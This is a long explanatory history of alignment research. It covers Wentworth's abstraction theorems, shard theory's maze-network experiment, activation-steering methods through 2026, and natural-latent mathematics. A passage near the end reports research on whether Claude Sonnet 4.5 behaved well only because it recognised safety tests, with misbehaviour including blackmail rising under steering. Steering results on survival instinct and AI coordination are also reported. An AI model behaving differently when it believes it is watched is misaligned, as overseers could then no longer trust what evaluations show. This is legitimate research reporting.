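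In his reply, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations, but doubted that this fully explained why he and Soares saw the work so differently. Soares had also offered a charitable reading, that Wentworth held some beliefs and separately had some suggestive mathematics, and never meant the mathematics to prove the beliefs. Wentworth rejected this reading when he commented on a draft, so the complaint about overselling was more than a misunderstanding of tone. Soares argued that a researcher who says "the theorems show" should be able to trace the English claim back to the mathematics, because colleagues rely on such statements without checking them. One reader from outside the field welcomed the review, having had the impression that alignment researchers mostly pursued their own agendas and seldom examined each other's.

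The most fundamental objection concerned the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. In a survey of people's heights, the parameters Θ might be the population's true average and spread, and the summary G is the sample's average and spread. Wentworth had reasoned that little information survives over long distances, so Θ is small and the convenient exponential form follows. Soares pointed out that the theorem needs a small G, which a small Θ doesn't guarantee. He had hoped the theory would explain why the world so often permits short summaries of local observations, but the theorem assumes that such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and said he had kept forgetting to distinguish the two quantities. Error terms could fix the problem with infinity, but even an error-tolerant definition of a good summary doesn't show that the world contains one.

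## Shard theory's first experiment: the maze network, 2023

When Lawrence Chan reviewed shard theory in December 2022, he asked for experiments to look for shards inside small game-playing networks. Turner soon ran one with a few junior researchers in the SERI MATS mentoring programme. In March 2023, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) described the results in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a paper with the same title and more careful statistics.

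### A mouse trained on one corner

The team took the network, already trained, from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who had been studying goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The network controls a mouse in a maze. At every step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has about 3.5 million weights. Because it has no memory, each move depends only on the current picture.

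Langosco's group trained the network with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block at the top right, and by the end the mouse found it nearly every time. A mouse could do well in those mazes either by seeking cheese or by going to the top right and looking for cheese only once it was close. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, which makes it possible to distinguish the two strategies.

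### What readers expected

Shortly before publishing, Turner asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to put probabilities on what the team would find. One question asked whether the network had a single objective that it plans over, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder than either. The replies varied widely. One reader gave the three options 10, 60 and 30 per cent, another gave them 10, 20 and 70, and a third put 99 per cent on "weirder". A fourth, who had been studying a network trained on a different game, put 80 per cent on a single objective.

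Readers agreed more about whether the team would conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly seeking the cheese and the other the corner. Those who gave clear answers put the probability between 60 and 85 per cent. One declined to guess what the researchers would decide to believe, and wrote "conclude what you want%". The broad finding was roughly what most of these readers expected, which limits how much it can support shard theory over other views.

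One commenter also predicted the behaviour quite well, guessing that the mouse would generally head for the top right but switch to the cheese when it was within about five squares, though the switch turned out to be gradual. Another pointed out that Turner had asked people what they expected, but not what they would expect if their favourite assumption were false. Without that second answer, it is easy to explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumption.

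### When the mouse went for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. The team therefore looked at mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. Otherwise it often went to the top right, but in some mazes it stopped well short of the corner. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed the mazes where it stopped short as exceptions. Turner later called that a mistake and concluded that the network's goals were richer than those two.

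The team used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements, to find out what the choice depended on. Three distances gave stable results: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. The larger any of these distances was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese.

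| Information used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess that the mouse gets the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| All except straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner had the most effect on whether the mouse went to it. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but did not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another. The number of steps to the cheese also mattered. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without moving the cheese, the mouse became much less likely to go to it.

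The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting of the three for shard theory. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that just wants cheese soon should count steps and ignore how close the cheese looks. Shard theory suggests that visual closeness should matter, because training strengthened moves towards cheese that looked close, and seeing cheese close by should activate that tendency again. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking for this effect, and the forum post reported it as a headline finding.

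Of the three influences, straight-line distance to the cheese has held up worst. It is strongly correlated with the number of steps to the cheese (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate with a regression. In April 2023, Peli Grietzer's *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* reported strong evidence for the other two influences and only weak evidence for this one. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Turner said he would no longer put it in the summary. The October paper nonetheless says that visual proximity activates the pursuit of cheese, though an appendix discusses this more cautiously.

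That appendix also covers the other networks from Langosco's group, which trained fifteen in all, each with the cheese in a top-right block of a different size. The two networks with the smallest blocks (1×1 and 2×2) never pursued cheese outside the top-right region. In the other thirteen, steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner always had the expected effect. The straight-line distance to the cheese had no effect in three of them and the opposite of the expected effect in one.

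### Subtracting the cheese

The team next tried to change the mouse's behaviour without retraining. They worked at a layer about halfway through the network, whose activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. That makes 32,768 activations in all. Their first idea went as follows:

1. Show the network a maze with cheese, with the mouse at the starting square, and record the activations at this layer.
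2. Remove the cheese from the picture and record them again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the "cheese vector" for that maze.
4. Let the mouse run through the maze with the cheese in place. At every step, subtract the cheese vector from the activations at this layer and let the rest of the computation continue as usual.

In symbols, if A(m, c, x) stands for the activations in maze m with cheese at c and the mouse at x, and x₀ is the starting square, the modified activations are

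A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + α · [A(m, c, x₀) − A(m, no cheese, x₀)]

with α = −1 for subtraction. At the starting square, the terms cancel and leave exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Nothing guarantees that this works once the mouse has moved, because the team computed the vector only at the start.

It still worked well. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so general damage alone doesn't explain the effect.

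The team first guessed that they had found something like an overall appetite for cheese. Adding the vector should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one particular place in the picture, so adding it would only repeat what the network already registers. If he was right, a cheese vector from one maze would work in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same position. As predicted, the vectors often worked in mazes whose cheese lay within about two squares of the original position, and a vector from a maze with cheese elsewhere had no effect. In some mazes the modified network behaved just as it did with no cheese present, though in a few it didn't. This evidence suggests that the cheese vector mostly changes what the network registers about the maze, not how strongly it is attracted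 to cheese.

One commenter expected the trick to work at every layer that is still decoding the picture, since deleting the cheese from the picture would obviously work. By this reasoning, the network starts to plan its moves at the layer where the trick stops working.

In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner also introduced a "top-right vector". He computed it by editing a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. The cheese vector worked only when subtracted, so neither vector could both strengthen and weaken a goal. When the team applied both vectors together, the mouse ignored the cheese and went further into the corner. This surprised the team because the network had never been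 trained to cope with such additions.

### Steering with one activation

Grietzer then looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. He and Turner found eleven such channels among the 128 by eye.

Turner guessed that moving the positive patch would change where the mouse went. The team chose another part of the maze and set a single activation in channel 55, at the matching grid position, to +5.5, several times its usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

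To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the mazes and aimed the mouse at each free square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves along the direct path of t steps:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. The score is a probability per step, not the chance of reaching the target square. A mouse that made the right move with probability 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without error less than 3 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the target after some pauses and wrong turns. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also have ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

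The edits worked best for targets near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Asked about the far corners, Turner guessed that the edits succeeded about 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, but he had not measured either. One forecaster had been 75 per cent confident that the team could not get the mouse to those corners of very large mazes even a third of the time. If Turner's guesses are accurate, that forecast was correct only for the bottom right.

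The team also tested whether the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was somewhere else, it changed in 40 per cent. The difference supports the team's reading that the channels track the cheese, but the reading is incomplete, because the first figure should have been zero if the channels carried nothing else.

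The contrast was smaller when the team averaged over every square of 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same position and by 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random one. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The contrast was weaker than Turner would have expected if the team's chosen channels carried only the cheese's position. He suspected that averaging obscured a few large changes at important squares, and that the team had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour.

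### Were these shards?

In a comment under the forum post, Turner wrote that the team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He listed three claims he took the work to support: agents have several goals that different situations activate, researchers can use past rewards to predict which goals will be active, and the goals consist of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. As an example of the last claim, he cited channels 55 and 42, which both track the cheese but have different effects when edited.

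One commenter questioned whether the team had found a motivation at all, asking why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's desire for cheese when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer answered that the different cheese channels seem to start slightly different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under particular conditions. Turner said that any motivation must reduce to mechanical parts that don't look like motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a location that tracks the cheese's position, and he considered channel 55 to be in that part.

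The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler things, but replied that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent, which might act on a false belief in many different ways. Turner agreed that this kind of control was not what interested him. The objection matters for Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search, because the edit to channel 55 seems to have changed the mouse's belief about where the cheese was without changing its goal.

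Grietzer raised a different rival explanation, that the mouse has a single fixed set of preferences. In this model, the mouse gains something on every turn for being close to the top right, and gains a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It cares less about later gains and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Fetching cheese far from the corner would then mean spending turns where it gains less, and a long path would delay the bonus. This would explain both well-supported effects without shards. Grietzer doubted that such a model would fit the data in a detailed comparison, but thought it deserved a fair test.

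Grietzer acknowledged that the statistics could not show whether the mouse had fixed preferences or was run by competing shards, because they cover only one choice per maze. A mouse with fixed preferences should keep the same priorities as it moves through a maze, while one run by competing shards might change them. Grietzer weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities did change. He had the network's move probabilities at every square of a maze, which could help test this, but had not yet used them to do so.

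Turner also used the result to argue against the view that training selects for reward first and leaves the network's built-in leanings to break ties. He argued that, on this view, the mouse should always go to the cheese, because going to the top-right block earns nothing unless the mouse finds the cheese there. A commenter doubted that anyone held the view, because it would predict that networks memorise their training data. Turner's argument also assumes the point in dispute, that going to the block is a separate goal. Without that assumption, the network is not a counterexample. As a whole, it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so it is one of the high-reward policies that the view allows.

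The experiment does not answer Richard Ngo's complaint about heuristics, because a heuristic for going up and to the right and another for approaching nearby cheese would together produce much the same statistics. To show something more specific, the team would have had to isolate how each shard scores the possible moves, measure how strongly each situation activates it, and use both to predict the mouse's choices. They found channels that partly account for the cheese-seeking, but no comparable channels for the corner. Turner wrote in the forum post that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of the cheese channels.

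The experiment counts against one simple alternative, that the network pursues only cheese and fails at random, because its failures were too predictable to be random. It also gives some support to shard theory's claim that training situations determine which goals form, since the networks trained on the smallest blocks ignored distant cheese.

### Better-trained and larger agents

One reader of Grietzer's analysis thought that little could be learned about smarter agents from such a weak network, and expected better agents to look more and more like pure cheese-finders. The reader also made a prediction that would be easy to test: the mouse would nearly always find the cheese if, during training, it sometimes appeared in the bottom right as well, or in 25 random squares across the maze. In that case, the shard-like behaviour would be an artefact of a narrow training set. Turner expected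 the behaviour to persist through many small changes to training, though he thought that scattering the cheese might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. He had also found a few videos in which even the network trained on the largest block, 15×15, did not go to the cheese.

The reader also proposed repeating the study with DreamerV3, a stronger reinforcement-learning method in which the agent learns a model of its environment. One commenter gave even odds that a Dreamer agent would reach the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time. Another comment called the proposed experiment interesting but doubted that it would do much to strengthen or weaken the case for shard theory in language models. If that is right, the original maze result can't do much to support that case either.

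The follow-ups with reinforcement-learning agents were small. In October 2023, a student at MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school pupils, presented work on applying the subtraction method to another set of simple grid games, using a "key vector" instead of the cheese vector, but the talk listed replication in the new games as future work. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) returned to mazes and reported that every layer of the network encodes the presence of cheese, but that this information affects the mouse's behaviour only in some parts of the maze. Nearby cheese had the strongest influence in the later layers, especially just before the output that estimates future reward. This fits the idea that an influence depends on the situation, but the evidence comes from the same kind of small maze-solving agent.

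The forum's list of later posts linking to Turner's contains, after September 2024, only a personal page of projects and a handful of comments, the latest from April 2026. It includes no post titled as a repetition of the study in a larger agent, though work published elsewhere might not appear there. The cheese vector's method was the part of the study that did move to much larger networks. In January 2023, after seeing it work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60 per cent chance that the same kind of arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values. By May he was adding vectors to the activations of GPT-2-XL.

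## Activation steering, 2023–2026

In a May 2023 forum post, Turner's team reported that the kind of subtraction behind the cheese vector could also change what the language model GPT-2-XL wrote. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, some four hundred times as many as the maze network. The team called the method Activation Addition. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) then tested it on more text and on newer models.

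### How to make a steering vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, GPT-2-XL keeps a list of 1,600 activations. Each of its 48 layers reads the lists, computes something from them and adds the result back in, and the final lists determine the prediction. Since the layers work by adding to the lists, a researcher can add something too:

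1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before some layer.
3. Subtract one set from the other. The result is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the text to be steered. Just before the same layer, add a multiple of the steering vector, then let the computation continue as usual.

In symbols,

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

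where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts, h is the activations for the text to be steered, and c sets the strength. The weights stay as they were, and no training takes place. The researcher finds a good layer and a good value of c by trial and error.

The team's best-known example used the prompts "Love" and "Hate", layer 6 and c = 5. GPT-2-XL treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the team added a space after "Love" to give both prompts two tokens. Every text also begins with the same marker, whose activations cancel in the subtraction, so the steering vector has 1,600 numbers for each of the two remaining tokens.

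The text to be steered was "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, the team added five times the vector to the activations for "I" and "hate". If one of the 1,600 numbers were 0.3 for "I", 0.8 for "Love" and 0.2 for "H" (invented values), the addition would raise the number for "I" to 0.3 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.3. The activations for "you" and "because" did not change at that point, but later layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the effect reached the end of the text.

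The model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it. The team chose this example from thirty attempts because they wanted a striking one without swearing. For the other examples in the post, they took the best of three.

They also found that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" gave results that weren't very loving. One reader doubted this, compared the two versions blind, and found no clear difference.

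### Weddings, anger and French

Hand-picked examples can't show whether a vector damages the model, so Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A good wedding vector should lower perplexity on sentences about weddings and leave it unchanged on other sentences. They found roughly this pattern in 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words like "bride" or "honeymoon".

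Adding the vector at layer 6 made the model write about weddings most often: more than 90 per cent of the steered texts mentioned them, compared with about 2 per cent normally. But in the forum post's tests, adding the vector before layer 9 made the model noticeably worse at predicting an essay about the shipping industry. Adding it at layers 10 to 17 improved the model's predictions of wedding text without this side effect.

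The team also tested some mundane explanations for the effect. Random vectors of the same size as an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector barely changed the output, so the vector's direction matters. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text made the model better at predicting wedding sentences but worse at predicting the shipping essay, so adding the vector isn't equivalent to adding a word to the prompt.

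Other results were harder to explain. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at c = 10, when the addition was nearly ten times as large as the model's own activations. The same words in lower case did almost nothing, although that vector was about as large. The anger vector left the text readable at c = 2,000, while a wedding vector reduced it to fragments at c = 100. The team pointed out that each layer rescales its input to a standard size. A very large addition therefore outweighs the original activations for the tokens it is added to, but the other tokens receive only the rescaled version. This explains why very large values can be harmless, but not why the wedding vector failed.

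The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French, and gave up. A reader then found one by collecting sentences that start in English and finish in French, and subtracting the all-English originals, though the model's French was poor. Nobody got a conditional instruction to work. A vector meant to make the model write a particular scream after the word "goose" produced only confused text about geese.

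Turner and colleagues later tried to make models less toxic. On OPT, an open model from 2022, their steering vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, the best result among the methods they compared on that model, but it also made the text less fluent. On the newer Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Prompting raised OPT's score to 0.200 and made its text far less fluent, so steering's advantage over prompting there is weak evidence about models that follow instructions well.

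### Averaging over many examples

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", picks up their difference in spelling as well as in feeling. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Turner was a co-author, and the published version gives the lead author's surname as Rimsky.

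Their pairs were multiple-choice questions with two possible answers. One question, for example, asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Answering yes counted as corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify it. The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and computed

v = (1/N) · Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

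where N is the number of questions, p is a question, c₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, and a is the activations at that letter in a chosen layer. Everything the two versions share cancels. So does the difference between "A" and "B", provided each letter is the matching answer about equally often. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of v at every token after the user's prompt.

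They tried this on two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They tested seven behaviours, using 50 new questions for each. Steering had the strongest effect around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They also compared steering with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to show the behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer that matched the behaviour.

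| Behaviour | Neither | Vector added | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
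| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both was better than using either alone on five of the seven. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, adding the vector should have raised the score but slightly lowered it.

Steering also affected free-form answers. When asked about eating only dessert, the smaller model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and warned about sugar and calories with it subtracted. Larger multiples of the vector made the writing worse. Within the range the researchers chose, scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

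They also compared the method with finetuning, or training the model further on the same questions. Finetuning reached high accuracy on the multiple-choice test. Adding the vector to a finetuned model pushed the behaviour further in both directions in only three of the seven cases. For refusal, steering a finetuned model towards refusing made it refuse less. But finetuning on the sycophancy questions did not carry over to free-form answers, whereas steering did.

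These experiments are better than those on GPT-2-XL because they cover several behaviours that matter for safety and test them on new questions. But most still measure a model's answers about itself. A higher probability for an answer that expresses a wish to survive doesn't show that the model would act to survive.

### Uneven effects

An average over 50 questions can rise even if the vector does nothing on some of them and backfires on others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs across a much broader set of behaviours and found that this happens often. For every behaviour they tested, the size of the effect varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Some behaviours did not respond properly at any layer or strength. For certain concepts, how well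 steering worked depended partly on irrelevant features of the question.

Steering backfires on some inputs, which is a serious problem for its use as a safeguard because those inputs may be the ones that matter. This also weakens the claim that a vector captures a concept like "corrigibility", because such a vector should push the model in the same direction whichever question it is answering.

Part of the trouble may come from the arithmetic. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that Contrastive Activation Addition adds the same amount whether or not the model was already about to show the behaviour, so the strength setting alone doesn't determine the result. For example, a model about to refuse and a model about to comply get the same push towards refusal but end up with different activations.

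Another possible cause is that the additions follow a straight line. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that this often doesn't match how a model's concepts are arranged. In their demonstration, Llama represents a set of concepts in a circle. A straight push soon leaves the circle, so they steer along the circle instead. This might make steering more precise, but researchers have to work out the shape first, so the method loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

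Related techniques have had similar difficulties. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially between models. The original studies had used only a handful of models. The paper did not test Contrastive Activation Addition, so its findings are a reason for caution about that method but not direct evidence against it.

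### Losing to prompts

Steering methods consistently did worse than both prompting and finetuning on AxBench, a large benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025. It measures whether researchers can get a model to work a given concept into its answer while the model still follows the user's instructions and writes fluently. The benchmark directly tested the hope, reasonable in 2023, that steering would do things prompts couldn't.

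Turner reached much the same conclusion in his own work at Google DeepMind. In early 2025, he and Mark Kurzeja described an attempt to make Google's Gemini models more truthful. Contrastive Activation Addition had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early signs suggested that it did not transfer to Gemini 1.5. They switched to a newer method, BiDPO, which trains a steering vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely than incorrect ones and subtracting it does the reverse.

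On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, 256 training questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gave these results:

- the steering vector raised the score on new questions by 16 percentage points;
- putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by 4 points;
- LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning, raised it by 17.8 points.

A steering vector trained for one step on a single question raised the score by about 10 points. This was promising because a steering vector is far smaller than even a lightweight finetuning update.

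Google then updated the model. On the second version, the vector raised the score from 75 to 92.6 per cent, as large a gain as before. But 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95 per cent, and LoRA did at least as well. The vector lost its advantage over prompting because the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. A group inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt now strongly preferred the system prompt.

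The vector had also seemed to improve results on a separate hallucination test, but the team discovered that someone had reversed the labels and the vector had made results worse. They came to think that both tests were of low quality, and that the vector might have captured simple patterns in the TruthfulQA questions instead of anything to do with truth.

Turner called the outcome "largely negative" and ended the project. He credited Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher who had been sceptical, with a better forecast than his own. In a comment, he recalled that losing a bet had hurt most. He still thought steering had narrower uses and gave clues about how language models work.

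### What developers use it for

Since 2025, the most persuasive reason to use steering vectors has been that researchers can change a model's activations without its cooperation. Prompting works only if the model cooperates. Telling a deceptive model to be honest may achieve nothing, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe a prompt that denies it.

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the best-known recent example. The researchers describe a character trait in words, and an automated procedure writes system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts, which is essentially the same calculation as in Contrastive Activation Addition. Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small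 open models. They used the vectors to steer the models, to monitor whether a model was drifting towards a trait, and to flag training data likely to cause such a drift.

The researchers also added the vector for an unwanted trait during finetuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, finetuning pushes the weights less in that direction. When the researchers remove the vector afterwards, the model has picked up less of the trait than it would have if finetuned without the vector.

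Anthropic used steering for a different purpose, to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised safety tests, which it often seemed to do. Prompting could hardly have answered this question. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, researchers steered against the model's internal representations of being in a test, and misbehaviour increased in some cases.

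However, these experiments need controls, such as adding vectors unrelated to testing to check that they have less effect. According to a second-hand account by gentic.news, the UK's AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, and found that unrelated vectors also changed the results. For example, a vector about where to put things on shelves affected blackmail. If the finding holds, a rise in bad behaviour after steering doesn't show that the model had been behaving well because it was being tested, since almost any disturbance of that size might cause the rise.

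By 2026, steering was an established research tool, useful for monitoring models and for investigating questions that can't be tested with prompts. It had not become the lightweight, general way to set a model's values that Turner's team had hoped for in 2023.

### Shard theory's share of the credit

Shard theory gave Turner's team a reason to expect steering to work. The forum post on GPT-2-XL credits Julian Schulz with a clear version of the argument, which starts from the idea that a network's weights encode its general behaviour, while its activations encode the situation it is in. If the network has one fixed goal, that goal is part of its general behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why editing activations should change it. If it has several shards that different situations switch on, then which shards are on depends on the situation. The activations must therefore contain that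 information, and editing them could switch a shard on or off.

Turner listed three conditions that would together be enough for a "be helpful" vector: the weights already contain the machinery for helpfulness, some direction in the activations engages it without disrupting everything else, and researchers can find two inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. He thought shard theory made the second condition likely, and the third likely if the second held. Finding the right inputs remained the main problem.

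Turner has also said that he would not have tried the maze project or its interventions without the theory. In MATS's *Team Shard*, a description of the mentoring programme they run, he and Alex Cloud credit shard theory with helping to make steering vectors possible. Turner knows best what led him to the idea, and there is no reason to doubt him.

But the method assumes much less than shard theory does. It needs a property of text to correspond to roughly the same direction in the activations across many prompts, and it needs the later layers to still work after the vector is added. Weddings are a topic rather than a value, and a network with a single fixed goal could represent them by a direction just as easily as a network full of shards could, so most of the GPT-2-XL results don't help to decide between the two. Tristan Hume suggested an experiment that would have come closer to doing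 so: tell a model to keep a secret unless it is given a password, then see whether an "I can't keep secrets" vector makes it reveal the secret. Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

Researchers had also developed similar methods without shard theory. In 2013, they were already adding and subtracting the vectors that represent words. By 2016, others could make a face in a generated image smile by adding the average difference between smiling and unsmiling faces. In May 2022, before the main essays on shard theory, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to Turner's on the smallest version of GPT-2. They hypothesised that a trained model already contains the information needed to produce any given sentence. For each sentence, they used an optimisation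 algorithm to find a vector that would make the model write it almost word for word.

Subramani and colleagues then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and 100 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding twice the difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant." Turner's team cited this as the closest earlier work and acknowledged that they weren't the first to steer a language model by adding vectors, but claimed to be the first to do so without optimisation.

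This simplified the method, since anyone could now make a vector in minutes from two prompts. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how much that mattered. One argued that taking an average difference is more or less a single step of optimisation, and that the team had adapted a well-explored idea to a purpose they cared about. Another called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, though within weeks he ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chat models, higher for what it could get systems to do.

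The strongest evidence that steering did not depend on shard theory is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which presented a similar method in June, only weeks after the forum post. Turner's team describe it as independent work. Li and colleagues had noticed that a simple classifier reading a model's activations could often tell true answers from false ones, even when the model itself answered falsely. They trained one classifier for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy. They then pushed the activations of the heads with the most accurate classifiers in the "true" direction while the model wrote its answer. This raised Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, though stronger pushes made its answers less helpful. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan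 and colleagues, 2023) presented a broader set of techniques, inspired by cognitive neuroscience, for reading and changing concepts such as honesty and power-seeking.

Steering would therefore almost certainly have appeared in 2023 without shard theory. The version that needs only two prompts might have taken longer, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which grew directly out of it, might have looked different. Turner has complained that later researchers cite the maze and GPT-2 papers too rarely. His team's experiments and forecasts give him a fair claim to recognition for seeing early how far the idea could go. The success of steering adds little to the evidence that language models contain shards.

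## The mathematics of natural latents, 2023–2025

In 2023, critics found that Wentworth's theorems on abstraction held only in infinite limits. That December, he and David Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, which replaced the endless chains and resampling with two conditions on a single variable. Both conditions tolerate a measured amount of error and apply to systems with as few as two observations. Over the next two years, they used these conditions to prove a theorem about translation. The theorem shows when one agent can be sure that another agent's internal variables determine the first agent's concept, even if the first agent knows almost nothing about how the other thinks.

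### Entropy and shared information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a variable that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. If it is zero, Y is a function of X.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

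I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero when they are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much more X reveals about Y once Z is known.

*A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates these ideas with a field of tulips and sunflowers. The sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red, so a plant's height helps to predict its colour. The species explains this connection, so among the sunflowers alone, height does not help to predict colour. Either height or colour is also enough to identify the species.

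### The two conditions

Let X1 and X2 be two observables, meaning two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let Λ (lambda) be a latent variable in the agent's model. Choose a small error ε. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- Mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ ε. Once Λ is known, the observables reveal almost nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε. Each observable on its own is almost enough to determine Λ.

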